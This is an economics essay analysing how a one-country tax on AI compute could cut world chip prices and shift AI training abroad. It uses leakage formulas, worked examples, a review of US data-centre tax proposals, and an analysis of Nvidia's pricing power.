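# How a one-country tax on AI compute could lower chip prices and encourage untaxed AI training

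## What a one-country compute tax is and how it could cheapen chips elsewhere

A compute tax is a tax on AI chips, the data centres that house them, or their use. If one country or coalition levies such a tax and the rest of the world does not, the world chip market can offset part of its effect. The tax makes computing more expensive at home, so firms there buy fewer chips. Weaker demand lowers the world price or shortens the wait for delivery. Buyers in other countries then buy more chips, and some of the AI development that the tax discouraged at home happens abroad, under other developers. Economists know the same pattern from climate policy, where a carbon tax in one region can lower the price of coal and oil everywhere else.

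The relevant chips are AI accelerators, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's TPUs, which are built for the calculations that train and run AI models. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers using a very large body of data, and for the biggest models it can occupy many thousands of chips for months. Inference is running a trained model, which happens every time a user submits a query. Many accelerators can do both, so a tax that discouraged only inference at home could still free up hardware for training abroad.

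"Compute" here means accelerators that a developer either buys or rents by the hour from a cloud company. Renting matters for the argument because it works across borders. A start-up that never buys a chip still gains from lower chip prices if cloud companies in its region pass the saving on in their hourly rates.

### Relocation and the chip price

The usual measure of this problem is the leakage rate, which is the rise in untaxed compute divided by the fall in taxed compute that the tax causes. In a hypothetical example, a tax cuts compute in the taxed jurisdictions by the equivalent of 100,000 chips, and compute in the untaxed jurisdictions rises by 30,000 chips as a result. The leakage rate is 30 per cent, and total compute falls by 70,000 chips instead of the 100,000 the taxing government might have expected.

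Those 30,000 chips can arrive abroad in two ways. In the relocation channel, a company that would have built a data centre in Virginia builds it in Canada, or rents capacity there, and trains the same model it had planned. In the chip-price channel, the company cancels the project instead of moving it, the chips it would have bought become cheaper or easier to get, and an unrelated developer in an untaxed country buys some of them.

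Relocation weakens the price channel, because a data centre in Canada needs chips just as one in Virginia does. If all 100,000 chips moved abroad, world demand and the chip price would not change, and leakage would be 100 per cent, all of it from relocation. The price falls only to the extent that the tax reduces world demand. A government that blocks relocation, for instance by taxing its own companies wherever they compute, will therefore see a larger drop in the chip price than one that lets the work leave. Total leakage should still be lower, but a larger share of it will come from cheaper chips.

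That remainder is also harder to police. The tax authority can usually reach a relocating company through its customers, staff or owners in the taxing country, but a developer who benefits from cheaper chips may have no connection with that country. How much the developer gains depends on how far chip makers cut output when demand weakens, how strongly untaxed buyers respond to a lower price, and how many chips the taxing country buys, since a small buyer cannot change the world price.

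### What a compute tax can fall on

Proposals called "compute taxes" differ considerably in what they would tax. In a Brookings Institution paper of January 2026, the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood distinguish taxes on a stock from taxes on a flow. Albrecht (2026), a critic of compute taxes, summarises the distinction in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*. A stock tax falls on GPUs, data centres and training clusters, so it is effectively a tax on capital. A flow tax falls on what they produce, such as AI services or tokens, the small units of text or other data that a model processes. Korinek and Lockwood are more sympathetic to the flow version, with an exemption for sales between businesses. Albrecht replies that the exemption makes it an ordinary sales tax on consumer AI services, which should no longer be called a compute tax.

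The stock version affects the chip price most directly, because a charge on each accelerator lowers what a buyer will offer for it. A tax on hours of use has the same effect indirectly. A chip is worth to its buyer what it will earn over its life, and an hourly charge reduces those earnings. The timing also differs. A company that has already paid for its chips will keep running them as long as the revenue covers the electricity and the tax, so an hourly charge may at first have little effect on existing use and mainly reduce new orders.

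A tax on data-centre revenue works much like an hourly charge that rises with the rental price. It can take a much larger share of a firm's profit than its rate suggests. In *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, an analysis from the Tax Foundation, a Washington think tank, Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson calculate that a 4 per cent tax on gross receipts can take 40 or even 200 per cent of a firm's net income, depending on its expenses. For example, a firm that makes ten cents of profit on each dollar of revenue before the tax would lose four of those cents to it.

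Electricity is the easiest tax base to meter, but it tracks compute least closely. Power is only one of a data centre's costs, so even a high electricity tax raises the cost of computing only modestly. The tax also encourages operators to replace old chips with newer ones that do more work per kilowatt-hour, which could raise demand for the latest accelerators even as total electricity use falls.

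Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a tax on tokens or on paid access to models covers inference and the products that companies build on existing models, but not the original development of those models. One option they describe for taxing training as well is a tax on purchases of data-centre compute, though they note that a large firm can avoid it by building its own data centre. To prevent this, the tax would also have to cover internal use. Since internal use has no price, the tax would have to be an amount per hour or per unit.

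A country must also choose whether to tax computing where the machines are or where the customer is. Faivre and Cen observe that consumption moves less easily than data centres do, which is a good argument for taxing by customer if the concern is relocation. But this would not stop chip prices from falling, because a tax on domestic customers reduces demand for chips wherever they run.

### Proposals and laws up to December 2026

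The Virginia General Assembly's *Data Center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) is already in force. It charges data-centre operators 1.1 cents for each kilowatt-hour they consume from July 2026 to the end of June 2028, whether or not they use it for AI. The state keeps at most $600 million a year and refunds the excess to operators in proportion to what they paid. Operators reach that cap at about 55 billion kilowatt-hours a year, and consumption above that level does not increase the industry's total tax after refunds.

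The tax was mainly meant to raise revenue. According to E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers*, the industry had long defended its tax breaks in the state by threatening to leave, and Senate Democrats bet that this threat had weakened as other states turned against data centres. TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites Its AI Data Center Tax Bargain* (2026) also describes the electricity charge as a reasonable stand-in for the costs that data centres impose on others. The new tax does not apply to chip purchases, and Virginia kept its sales-tax exemption for qualifying data-centre equipment, as Wingfield (2026) explains in *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax*. An accelerator that draws one kilowatt around the clock owes about $96 a year under the new tax, while the hardware typically sells for tens of thousands of dollars. That seems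 too little to change the world chip price noticeably.

The most developed federal plan comes from Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee. *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), a white paper by the committee's Democratic staff, first set out the plan in August. It would end several federal tax breaks for new data centres, including the rule that lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment in the first year. It would also impose an excise tax on the gross receipts of data-centre operators in the United States, at a "low single-digit rate". For all but the largest companies, the tax would shrink in proportion to the share of a centre's assets that date from before 2024.

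The staff saw the self-supply problem that Faivre and Cen describe. A company that runs its own AI service in its own data centre has no receipts from that centre to tax. The white paper would therefore assign a minimum level of receipts to the biggest operators, for example those with more than $25 billion of data-centre assets. This minimum would equal the centre's costs, including part of the cost of its equipment, plus a profit margin. For these companies the tax would rise with their spending on chips, so it would be closer to a stock tax than an ordinary gross-receipts tax is.

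The white paper leaves open how to treat data centres abroad that serve American customers, although data centres in space would pay the tax on services to US customers. It says that any rule for data centres abroad should take account of the American lead in data centres and of barriers other than tax that might keep the work at home. Such barriers could well limit relocation, but they would not stop a foreign developer from buying a chip that an American company no longer wanted.

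Wyden released draft legislative text on 23 October. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security, Fair Contributions* (2026) presents the excise tax as a way to fund assistance for workers, alongside a separate bill that would strengthen unemployment insurance and support people who lose their jobs to AI. The plan does not aim to slow AI. The white paper puts this year's data-centre spending by the largest cloud and technology companies at roughly $700 billion and says that the proposals will not end data-centre development or endanger American leadership in AI. If that is right, the tax will have little effect on chip demand and even less on chip prices.

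In May, Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts called for an excise tax on the energy that AI data centres use, in an op-ed announced in her office's *Warren for TIME* (2026). She wants to share the gains from AI, and Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) quotes her on using the money for health care, guaranteed jobs and education. It also reports that Representative Greg Casar of Texas called for a token tax. In the House, Representative Salinas's *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act* (2026) would tax data-centre electricity nationally and pay the proceeds into federal trust funds. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia has a narrower bill that would only withdraw the first-year deduction from AI data centres, except those in buildings that meet a high environmental standard. That comes close to a mild tax on buying chips, since companies would still deduct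 the full cost over later years.

A few people want less AI, or slower AI. Albrecht quotes the Nobel laureate Simon Johnson, who called a compute tax a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation". Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50 per cent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. In his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, he argues that the public must be able to slow the technology down. A transfer of shares does not itself raise the cost of buying more chips. But if the public fund used its votes to make the companies buy fewer chips, world demand would fall just as it would under a tax.

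Gordon and Patel point out a tension in all these plans in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*: a tax that sharply reduces AI use shrinks its own base, while one that raises serious money probably does little to slow AI down. The more demand a tax removes, the more it lowers chip prices. The proposals now before Congress mostly seek revenue, so they would barely test this effect, but a tax heavy enough to hold back frontier training would.

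### What the literature on AI taxes covers

Writers on AI taxation have discussed leakage a fair amount, but nearly always as relocation. Albrecht expects a unilateral American tax to push training runs to Canada, the Gulf states or wherever electricity is cheap. Lautz and colleagues warn that the Wyden and Warner plans could drive investment overseas. Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota told Roll Call that if AI development in general is taxed, "it goes elsewhere". These predictions are reasonable because data centres are mobile, but none of the three estimates how much would move.

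Faivre and Cen discuss the subject at the greatest length. They describe "jurisdictional shopping", in which firms move data centres, model training or reported profits to places with lower taxes, and recommend that jurisdictions coordinate. They also come close to describing the chip-price channel. Using a textbook supply-and-demand diagram, they note that a tax on buyers lowers the price sellers receive while raising the total buyers pay. The channel also requires a group of buyers who face the lower price but don't owe the tax, and their diagram has only one market, in which every buyer pays the tax.

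Faivre and Cen, Albrecht, Gordon and Patel, and Lautz and colleagues all give no figure for how a compute tax would affect world chip or cloud prices. Lautz and colleagues do model Warner's bill numerically, but they estimate its effects on federal revenue ($29.9 billion over ten years, before counting effects on growth) and the size of the American economy (less than 0.05 per cent smaller in the long run). The field is new and growing quickly. By October, *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) listed taxes on everything from data-centre water to chip exports. An estimate of the price effect may exist, but there appears to be no direct one for AI compute.

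The purposes of the proposals probably explain much of the gap. A finance ministry loses revenue when a data centre moves abroad, but almost none when a foreign buyer gets a cheaper chip. A Virginia resident worried about electricity bills has no reason to care about foreign chip prices either. Cheaper chips abroad matter mainly to a government that wants to reduce dangerous AI development worldwide, because a model trained abroad can do harm across borders. Faivre and Cen include catastrophic risk among the harms that might justify a tax, but for the risks of very large models they suggest taxes on excess profits, which don't add to the cost of an additional chip.

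## How a tax moves prices in a competitive chip market

Adding untaxed buyers to Faivre and Cen's one-market diagram turns it into a model of the chip-price channel. Estimating this leakage requires a model because nobody could observe it directly, even with a tax in force. A developer in Brazil who buys one more chip than planned cannot tell whether a tax in the United States made it affordable. Oil economists have the same difficulty. Prest, Fell and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions*, point out that if a well in New Mexico closes and a producer elsewhere pumps half a barrel more in response, no one can observe the connection, so leakage estimates typically come from models of the world market. The formulas for AI compute are only derivations, and nobody appears to have tested them on chip data.

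### The fall in the world price

Suppose many competing sellers supply identical accelerators to the whole world at one price. A coalition of countries then charges its own buyers a tax on each chip. To isolate the price channel, suppose also that no work relocates, so a taxed buyer either pays up or goes without. The outcome depends on five quantities:

- s is the taxed jurisdictions' share of world demand before the tax.
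- e_T is the demand elasticity of taxed buyers, the percentage by which they cut purchases when their price rises by 1 per cent.
- e_U is the demand elasticity of untaxed buyers.
- h is the supply elasticity, the percentage by which sellers change output when the price they receive changes by 1 per cent.
- r is the tax as a share of the chip's price.

Call the percentage change in the world price x. Taxed buyers pay the world price plus the tax, so their cost per chip changes by r + x and they cut purchases by e_T·(r + x). They make up a share s of the market, which means that world demand falls by s·e_T·(r + x). Untaxed buyers notice only the change in the world price. Their response changes world demand by −(1 − s)·e_U·x, an increase if x is negative. Sellers change output by h·x. The market clears when the change in output equals the change in total purchases:

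h·x = −s·e_T·(r + x) − (1 − s)·e_U·x

Collecting the terms in x gives the change in the world price:

x = −s·e_T·r / (h + s·e_T + (1 − s)·e_U)

The top of the fraction is the drop in world demand that the tax would cause if the world price did not change. The bottom adds up the responses to a 1 per cent fall in that price. Sellers cut world output by h per cent, taxed buyers buy some of the chips they had given up (s·e_T), and untaxed buyers buy more than before ((1 − s)·e_U). Each response narrows the gap between output and purchases, so the stronger the responses are, the less the price has to fall.

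Prest and colleagues derive their oil result the same way, but start from a cut in supply. They set world supply equal to world demand, work out how the price responds to withdrawing one barrel, and weight each region's elasticity by its share of the market. Swapping buyers and sellers gives the chip result. This symmetry is easy to overlook. Prest (2022) writes in *Partners, Not Rivals* that analysts often raise leakage as an objection to limits on oil drilling but typically ignore it when they assess fuel-economy standards, even though those standards make oil cheaper for drivers in other countries.

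### The leakage rate

Every chip that taxed buyers give up either goes to an untaxed buyer or never gets made. For each 1 per cent fall in the price, untaxed buyers take an extra (1 − s)·e_U per cent of world output and sellers withdraw h per cent. The fall in taxed compute must equal the sum of the two, so the leakage rate is:

leakage rate = (1 − s)·e_U / (h + (1 − s)·e_U)

The tax rate and the taxed buyers' elasticity do not appear in this formula. They affect how many chips taxed buyers give up, but the share of those chips that goes to untaxed buyers depends on how strongly untaxed buyers respond to a lower price compared with chip makers. Doubling a small tax roughly doubles both the number of chips given up at home and the number of extra chips bought abroad, so the leakage rate stays about the same. A government therefore cannot reduce its leakage rate by choosing a lower tax, although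 fewer chips will move abroad in total.

*Climate Policies in a Fossil Fuel Producing Country* (Fæhn, Hagem and colleagues, 2014) presents a theoretical model of Norway in which the government directly sets home consumption of each fuel. The leakage rate therefore doesn't depend on how the government achieves a cut in consumption. Under ordinary assumptions, the rate is between zero and one.

The elasticities also have the same directional effects here that climate economists find for fuel. *Understanding Carbon Leakage* (Böhringer and Rosendahl, 2026) finds that leakage through the fuel market falls as fuel supply becomes more elastic and rises as fuel demand becomes more elastic.

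### A worked example

In this example, a coalition that accounts for 70 per cent of world demand levies a 20 per cent tax, and both demand elasticities equal 1. These inputs were chosen to make the arithmetic easy and are not estimates for the chip market. If the world price did not change, the tax would cut world demand by 14 per cent (0.7 × 1 × 20 per cent). The table shows the outcome for four supply elasticities, with changes in compute as percentages of the world total before the tax.

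| Supply elasticity | World price | Price paid by taxed buyers | Taxed compute | Untaxed compute | World compute | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −14% | +6% | −4.2 | +4.2 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.2 | −11.7% | +8.3% | −5.8 | +3.5 | −2.3 | 60% |
| 1 | −7% | +13% | −9.1 | +2.1 | −7.0 | 23% |
| 3 | −3.5% | +16.5% | −11.6 | +1.1 | −10.5 | 9% |

With a supply elasticity of zero, chip makers produce the same number of chips at any price. The price falls until buyers take them all, and the tax only changes who owns them. Boeters and Bollen (2012), in *Fossil Fuel Supply, Leakage and the Effectiveness of Border Measures*, use the same extreme case to explain fuel leakage: if the supply of fuel is fixed, a climate policy does not change world use. The chip tax would still raise revenue, mostly from the chip makers' margins, since they lose 14 of the 20 percentage points. At a supply elasticity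 of 3, the taxed buyers bear 16.5 points, and world compute falls by nearly as much as they give up.

The leakage rate understates how far such a tax would fall short of a naive forecast. In the row with a supply elasticity of 1, an official who multiplied the tax by the home elasticity would expect home compute to fall by 20 per cent and world compute by 14 per cent. Home compute would actually fall by 13 per cent and world compute by 7 per cent. Extra purchases abroad account for only 2.1 points of the 7-point shortfall in world compute. The other 4.9 points arise because the pre-tax price drops for taxed buyers too, so they cut their purchases by less than the official expected.

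Prest and colleagues' rate for oil counts replacement barrels from all sellers, including any in the region that made the cut. It is about 50 per cent when supply and demand are equally elastic. The equivalent figure in the chip example is also 50 per cent, while the leakage rate, which counts only the rebound abroad, is 23 per cent. A comparison between oil and chips has to use the same measure for both. The 23 per cent is more relevant to a government worried about what developers abroad will train, because the rest of the rebound stays with companies that it can regulate.

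The formulas are exact for a tax of any size only if the supply and demand curves are straight lines, and a 20 per cent tax is not especially small. If the elasticities are constant along the curves instead, the price in the same row falls by 6.4 per cent rather than 7, and the leakage rate is 24 per cent rather than 23. A tax equal to the pre-tax price of a chip would raise the leakage rate to about 28 per cent. These corrections are modest, but a larger one would be needed if chip supply became less elastic as output shrank. Boeters and Bollen show that a common way of modelling fuel supply can have this property, so that each further cut by a large coalition leaks more than the one before.

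### Larger coalitions

A small country's tax barely moves the world chip price, but it can still cause substantial leakage. Under the formula, if a country with 1 per cent of world demand levies the 20 per cent tax, and all three elasticities equal 1, the price falls by only 0.1 per cent. But the other 99 per cent of the market also gets the lower price, and its extra purchases add up to almost half of the fall in the taxing country's purchases. Fæhn and colleagues make the same point about Norway. The country is too small to shift fuel prices much, yet the change in consumption abroad may well be of the same order as the change at home.

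The leakage rate drops as more countries join, because fewer untaxed buyers remain to pick up the chips. With the same elasticities, the rate is 41 per cent for a coalition with 30 per cent of world demand, 33 per cent at half of world demand, and 9 per cent at 90 per cent. Size helps less when supply hardly responds to price. At a supply elasticity of 0.2, a third of the reduction by a coalition with 90 per cent of world demand still reappears elsewhere. At an elasticity of zero, the leakage rate stays at 100 per cent while any untaxed buyers remain.

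Böhringer, Fischer and Rosendahl (2011), in *Cost-effective unilateral climate policy design*, also find that the leakage rate shrinks as the coalition grows. Their theoretical model has no fuel price, and leakage occurs because customers switch to goods from countries without a carbon price, so it is closer to the relocation channel. Two different mechanisms therefore produce the same pattern, which gives some reason to expect it to hold when both operate.

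Each country that stays outside, however, gains more from a larger coalition, because chip prices fall further. The world price falls by 3 per cent when the coalition has 30 per cent of demand and by 9 per cent when it has 90 per cent. An untaxed developer therefore gains most when nearly everyone else pays the tax, although untaxed developers as a group then matter least to the world total. This could make a tax agreement harder to sustain. Asheim and Harstad, in *Complementary Climate Policies for Supply and Demand*, find that climate treaties aimed only at demand lower the fuel price and so raise the gains from trade for a country that defects. A country that left a compute-tax coalition would likewise escape the tax and could buy chips at the reduced world price.

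### A tax on training but not inference

A government concerned about dangerous models might tax training but not inference. Some AI rules already single out training. *Position* (2026), a paper that favours a tax on tokens, notes that the EU AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI (since revoked) both use the number of calculations in a training run as a rough measure of a model's capability and risk.

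A chip that leaves a taxed training cluster can move to untaxed inference in the same country. In the price formula, the taxed share s therefore covers only the coalition's training, and the coalition's inference counts as untaxed demand. World demand and the chip price fall by less than they would if the tax also covered inference.

In this illustration, training accounts for 30 percentage points of the coalition's 70 per cent share of world demand, and inference accounts for the other 40. The tax is still 20 per cent and demand elasticities are still 1. Changes in compute are again percentages of the world total.

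| Tax base and supply elasticity | World price | Home training | Home inference | Compute abroad | World compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All compute, elasticity 1 | −7% | −3.9 | −5.2 | +2.1 | −7.0 |
| Training only, elasticity 1 | −3% | −5.1 | +1.2 | +0.9 | −3.0 |
| All compute, elasticity 0 | −14% | −1.8 | −2.4 | +4.2 | 0 |
| Training only, elasticity 0 | −6% | −4.2 | +2.4 | +1.8 | 0 |

A tax on training alone cuts home training by more than a tax on all compute does, and it increases compute abroad by less. With a supply elasticity of 1, the training tax raises compute abroad by 0.9 points and lowers home training by 5.1, a ratio of about 18 per cent. The ratio is 54 per cent under the tax on all compute, because that tax also pushes chips out of home inference and so lowers the price further. Under the training tax, home inference absorbs some of the chips that training gives up.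 The usual leakage rate does not reflect this advantage, because it divides the rise in compute abroad by the fall in total home compute. That fall is 3.9 points under the training tax, which gives a leakage rate of 23 per cent, the same as under the tax on all compute.

In the rows with fixed supply, world compute does not fall, whichever tax the coalition chooses. The EU's cap on carbon emissions has a similar effect. *Overlapping Climate Policies* (2021) calls this a "waterbed" because, under a fixed cap, a power company that cuts its emissions by one tonne frees a permit for somebody else to emit one tonne. A fixed number of chips would work like a fixed number of permits, except that a tonne of carbon does the same harm whoever emits it, while a government may care a great deal whether a chip trains a new model or runs an old one.

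A tax on tokens would cover only inference, so it would instead encourage training inside the coalition. In the same example with a supply elasticity of 1, the chip price falls by 4 per cent and training inside the coalition rises by 1.2 percentage points of world compute.

These results treat training and inference as separate demands that compete for the same chips, which is only partly right. Companies train models to earn money from running them, so a token tax would lower the expected return on training and could well reduce training despite the cheaper chips. A training tax would leave companies with fewer new models to run. Training and inference are also hard to tell apart. In much of today's training, a model generates large numbers of answers for scoring, which is nearly the same work a data centre does when it serves customers. If companies could pass off training as inference,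 a training tax would raise less revenue and reduce home training by less than the table implies.

### What the formulas assume

The model assumes that all buyers face one world price before tax. Real fuel markets fit this assumption to varying degrees. Rosendahl and Strand (2009), in *Carbon leakage from the clean development mechanism*, describe the oil market as close to global, gas as mostly regional, and coal as partly divided by transport costs, which made up about 30 per cent of the cost of Australian coal delivered to India between 1999 and 2005. They observe that leakage from climate policy in rich countries is typically highest when fuel markets are global, because the fall in demand then lowers the price for more buyers elsewhere. Accelerators cost very little to ship relative to their price, so judging by freight alone, the chip market should be close to global, like the oil market.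 Export controls can still divide it. A country that cannot legally buy the chips gains nothing directly from a lower price, and more of the surplus stays with buyers who can.

The price also has to adjust until purchases match output. If chip makers ration their output at a set price, a cancelled order can shorten another buyer's wait without changing the price. A dominant seller may also cut production or hold its price instead of accepting the market price.

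The assumption that all chips are alike is doubtful. A foreign start-up can use a GPU that an American company no longer wants, but it cannot so easily use a chip that a cloud company designed for its own data centres. If that cloud company orders fewer chips, it frees factory time and memory, which another designer has to turn into a product that the start-up can buy. Leakage would then be delayed, and some of it might never happen. A tax that fell mostly on companies with their own chip designs would therefore cause less leakage at first than one that fell on buyers of standard GPUs.

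The calculation holds production capacity constant, which is more realistic over short periods than long ones. For oil, Prest and colleagues report that elasticities over a few months are small and often indistinguishable from zero, while those over longer periods tend to be much larger. They recommend using the long-run values to estimate leakage. If chip supply behaves similarly, a new compute tax would begin near the top row of the first table, with most of the freed chips going abroad, and move down the rows as chip makers scaled back their plans. In a growing industry, they could do this without closing anything, by building fewer new production lines than they would have without the tax. For a government that wants to slow training over the next year or two, the upper rows matter more than the lower ones.

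## How Nvidia's pricing power changes the result

Unlike sellers in the competitive model, Nvidia chooses its prices. For the quarter to 25 October 2026, it reported revenue of $115.8 billion and a gross margin of 74.8 per cent, so the goods it sold cost it about 25 cents for every dollar it received. A seller with that margin can respond to a tax by cutting its price, holding it or even raising it. Nvidia's choice largely determines whether chips become cheaper abroad.

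### Nvidia's margins and market position

A shortage raises margins even where sellers compete, so a wide margin alone does not prove pricing power. But Nvidia's gross margin has barely changed while its revenue has roughly doubled. Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, puts the margin a year earlier at 73.4 per cent. A shortage alone could explain the steady margin only if demand had grown just fast enough to keep pace with supply.

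Nvidia expects the margin to dip to 71–72 per cent in the current quarter, then recover to 72–73 per cent in fiscal 2028, which begins around the end of January 2027. The source is 东方财富网's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), a Chinese summary and partial transcript of Nvidia's November investor call. The timing fits a price rise that Nvidia had already announced. Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026) reports that customers learned in August that systems shipped from early 2027, including the flagship Vera Rubin and Grace Blackwell models, would cost over 15 per cent more. Morganbesser's *Nvidia says it’s raising some prices more than 15%* (2026) and Stanciuc's *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%* (2026) both attribute the increase to soaring memory costs.

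Rising costs also prompted Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for fiscal 2028, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). Nvidia has announced general price increases rather than different prices for different countries. Management told investors that it was confident in its pricing but might adjust it as competition changed.

That competition comes partly from Nvidia's own customers. The largest cloud companies, or hyperscalers, bought $60.1 billion of its data-centre products in the quarter, 56 per cent of the total. The other $47.5 billion came from buyers including AI developers, ordinary businesses and "neoclouds", smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Tunguz (2026) points out in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* that the hyperscalers are designing chips to replace Nvidia's,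 while the neoclouds design none and need Nvidia's financial support. AMD also sells accelerators to both groups.

Nvidia's share of world AI compute is hard to measure precisely because cloud companies that make chips for themselves do not sell them at a market price. Comparing spending would exaggerate Nvidia's share, since its prices include a large margin while in-house chips are recorded at closer to cost. For the chip-price channel, Nvidia's share matters less than whether buyers could switch. An untaxed start-up that wants standard GPUs has few alternatives to Nvidia, while a hyperscaler has more and can bargain harder.

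### Pass-through when one company sets the price

Pass-through is the share of a tax that ends up in the price buyers pay. If it is 60 per cent, the seller absorbs the other 40 by cutting its own price. Weyl and Fabinger (2012), in *Pass-through as an Economic Tool*, a paper that appeared in the *Journal of Political Economy* the following year, show that this accounting holds for a monopolist as well as for competing sellers. They derive the following formula for a monopolist, here with simpler symbols:

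pass-through = 1 / (1 + (e − 1)/h + k)

Here e is the demand elasticity, and h measures how easily the company can expand output without raising the cost of the last chip. The term k depends on the shape of the demand curve and has no counterpart in the competitive formula, where pass-through is 1 / (1 + e/h).

If each additional chip costs the same to make and there is capacity to spare, h is infinite and the middle term disappears. Competing sellers would then pass on the whole tax because they have no margin to give up. A monopolist's response depends on k. For a straight-line demand curve, k is 1, so buyers and the monopolist each bear half the tax. For an exponential curve, where each extra dollar on the price cuts sales by the same percentage, k is 0 and buyers bear all of it. If demand elasticity is the same at every price, k is negative and the buyers' price rises by more than the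 tax. At an elasticity of 1.5, it rises by three times the tax.

These differences arise because a monopolist weighs the extra margin a higher price earns on the chips it still sells against the sales it loses. With a straight-line demand curve, buyers quickly become more sensitive to price as their costs rise, so a tax makes a discount more worthwhile. With constant elasticity, buyers respond to percentage changes in price, and a $1,000 discount is a smaller percentage of what they pay once the tax is included. The discount therefore wins back fewer sales, which gives the monopolist less reason to offer it.

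Nobody appears to have measured the shape of demand for accelerators. Weyl and Fabinger suggest that pass-through tends to be high for niche products that buyers value very differently, and lower for products that save every buyer about the same amount of money. AI chips partly fit both descriptions. Neoclouds that rent out the same GPU at similar hourly rates should value it similarly, but a frontier developer racing to finish a model may be willing to pay several times as much as a company that wants to automate its invoices.

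Nvidia's response to higher memory prices gives a rough indication of how it passes on costs. If its prices rose by 15 per cent across all products and its gross margin settled at 72.5 per cent, then for each $100 of sales at the old prices, costs would have risen by about $6.40 and prices by $15. Nvidia would have passed on more than the full increase in costs, which suggests a demand curve closer to constant elasticity than to a straight line. But demand for AI chips was also growing strongly, and Nvidia was switching to a new generation of products, so the price rise may be due as much to scarcity as to higher costs.

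### One world price or regional prices

A worked example shows how much the result depends on whether Nvidia charges everyone the same price. In the example, demand per unit of market size is 100 minus the price buyers pay, each chip costs 20 to make, and the taxed jurisdictions account for 70 per cent of the market. Without a tax, and with spare capacity, Nvidia's most profitable price is 60, at which it sells 40 chips. Its margin is then 67 per cent, a little below its real margin, but the other numbers are only illustrative. The taxed jurisdictions then introduce a tax of 20 per chip.

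| Case | Untaxed price | Taxed buyers pay | Taxed compute | Untaxed compute | World compute | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity, no tax | 60 | 60 | 28 | 12 | 40 | – |
| Spare capacity, one world price | 53 | 73 | 18.9 | 14.1 | 33 | 23% |
| Spare capacity, regional prices | 60 | 70 | 21 | 12 | 33 | 0% |
| Capacity of 30, no tax | 70 | 70 | 21 | 9 | 30 | – |
| Capacity of 30, one world price | 56 | 76 | 16.8 | 13.2 | 30 | 100% |
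| Capacity of 30, regional prices | 63 | 73 | 18.9 | 11.1 | 30 | 100% |

If Nvidia charges one world price and has spare capacity, it cuts the price from 60 to 53 to win back some of the taxed buyers. Untaxed buyers get the same discount and buy 2.1 more chips. Competing sellers with the same constant costs would already have driven the price down to their cost of 20, so they could not cut it further in response to the tax, and leakage would be zero. Nvidia's margin therefore makes leakage possible in this example. But the competitive market would also sell twice as many chips, so a government that wants less AI compute in the world has no reason to prefer it.

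An effective rival would reduce leakage without eliminating it. If two identical companies each choose how many chips to make, taking the other's output as given, the tax lowers the world price by 4.7 instead of 7 and the leakage rate is 13 per cent. Stronger competition from AMD could therefore reduce this part of the problem, provided both companies had spare capacity.

If Nvidia can set separate regional prices, it offers the discount only in the taxed jurisdictions. It charges 50 there, so buyers pay 70 with the tax, and it keeps the price at 60 everywhere else, so untaxed developers gain nothing. World output is 33 whether Nvidia sets one world price or regional prices, but regional pricing leaves more chips in the taxed countries and fewer abroad. The equal totals depend on the straight-line demand curve. *Pass-Through as an Economic Tool* (Miklós-Thal and Shaffer 2021), a follow-up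 to Weyl and Fabinger's paper with the same main title, shows that some of the original paper's formulas for regional pricing are exact for large changes only with such a curve.

Limited capacity changes the result more than regional pricing does. With only 30 chips to sell, Nvidia would charge 70 before the tax and would still make all 30 after it, so every chip that taxed buyers give up goes abroad. Regional pricing halves the number that move, from 4.2 to 2.1, because Nvidia again gives the taxed region a larger discount. But Nvidia still has to lower the price for untaxed buyers from 70 to 63 to sell them those 2.1 chips.

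Other demand curves give very different results when capacity is ample. Starting from the same price and cost, exponential demand would leave the world price at 60 and leakage at zero, even without regional pricing. With a constant elasticity of 1.5, Nvidia would raise its world price to about 83, and untaxed developers would buy almost 40 per cent fewer chips. The tax would then reduce compute abroad as well as at home. If the elasticity were constant, a tax set as a percentage of the price would instead leave the world price unchanged, because it would cut taxed purchases by the same proportion whatever Nvidia charged. A government cannot rely on any of these results until someone estimates the shape of demand, and none of them would make a tax effective when capacity is fixed.

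### Whether Nvidia could charge by region

For regional pricing to work, Nvidia would have to charge different prices and stop buyers from moving chips or rented computing from the cheaper region to the more expensive one. On the November earnings call, Colette Kress, the interim chief executive and chief financial officer, told analysts that Nvidia charges all customers the same and that shipments depend on whether customers' sites and funding are ready. *直击英伟达财报电话会，Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (王 and 谭, 2026), another Chinese account of the call, reports the same answer.

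Nvidia seems to have little to gain from switching to regional prices. In the example, they raise its profit by about 2 per cent over the best single price, whether capacity is ample or limited. Nvidia would also have to explain to foreign customers and their governments why American buyers paid less before tax. It might still quietly make exceptions to a single price for its largest customers.

Even if Nvidia charges every buyer the same chip price, it may still offer some of them better terms. *NVIDIA Disrupts Tech Supply Chain With New GPU Revenue Sharing Model* (Sweezy, 2026) describes a plan under which Nvidia provides credit support to selected cloud partners, such as Sharon AI and Firmus, and receives a share of their long-term revenue. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* compares the company to a central bank that backs both its customers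 and their demand.

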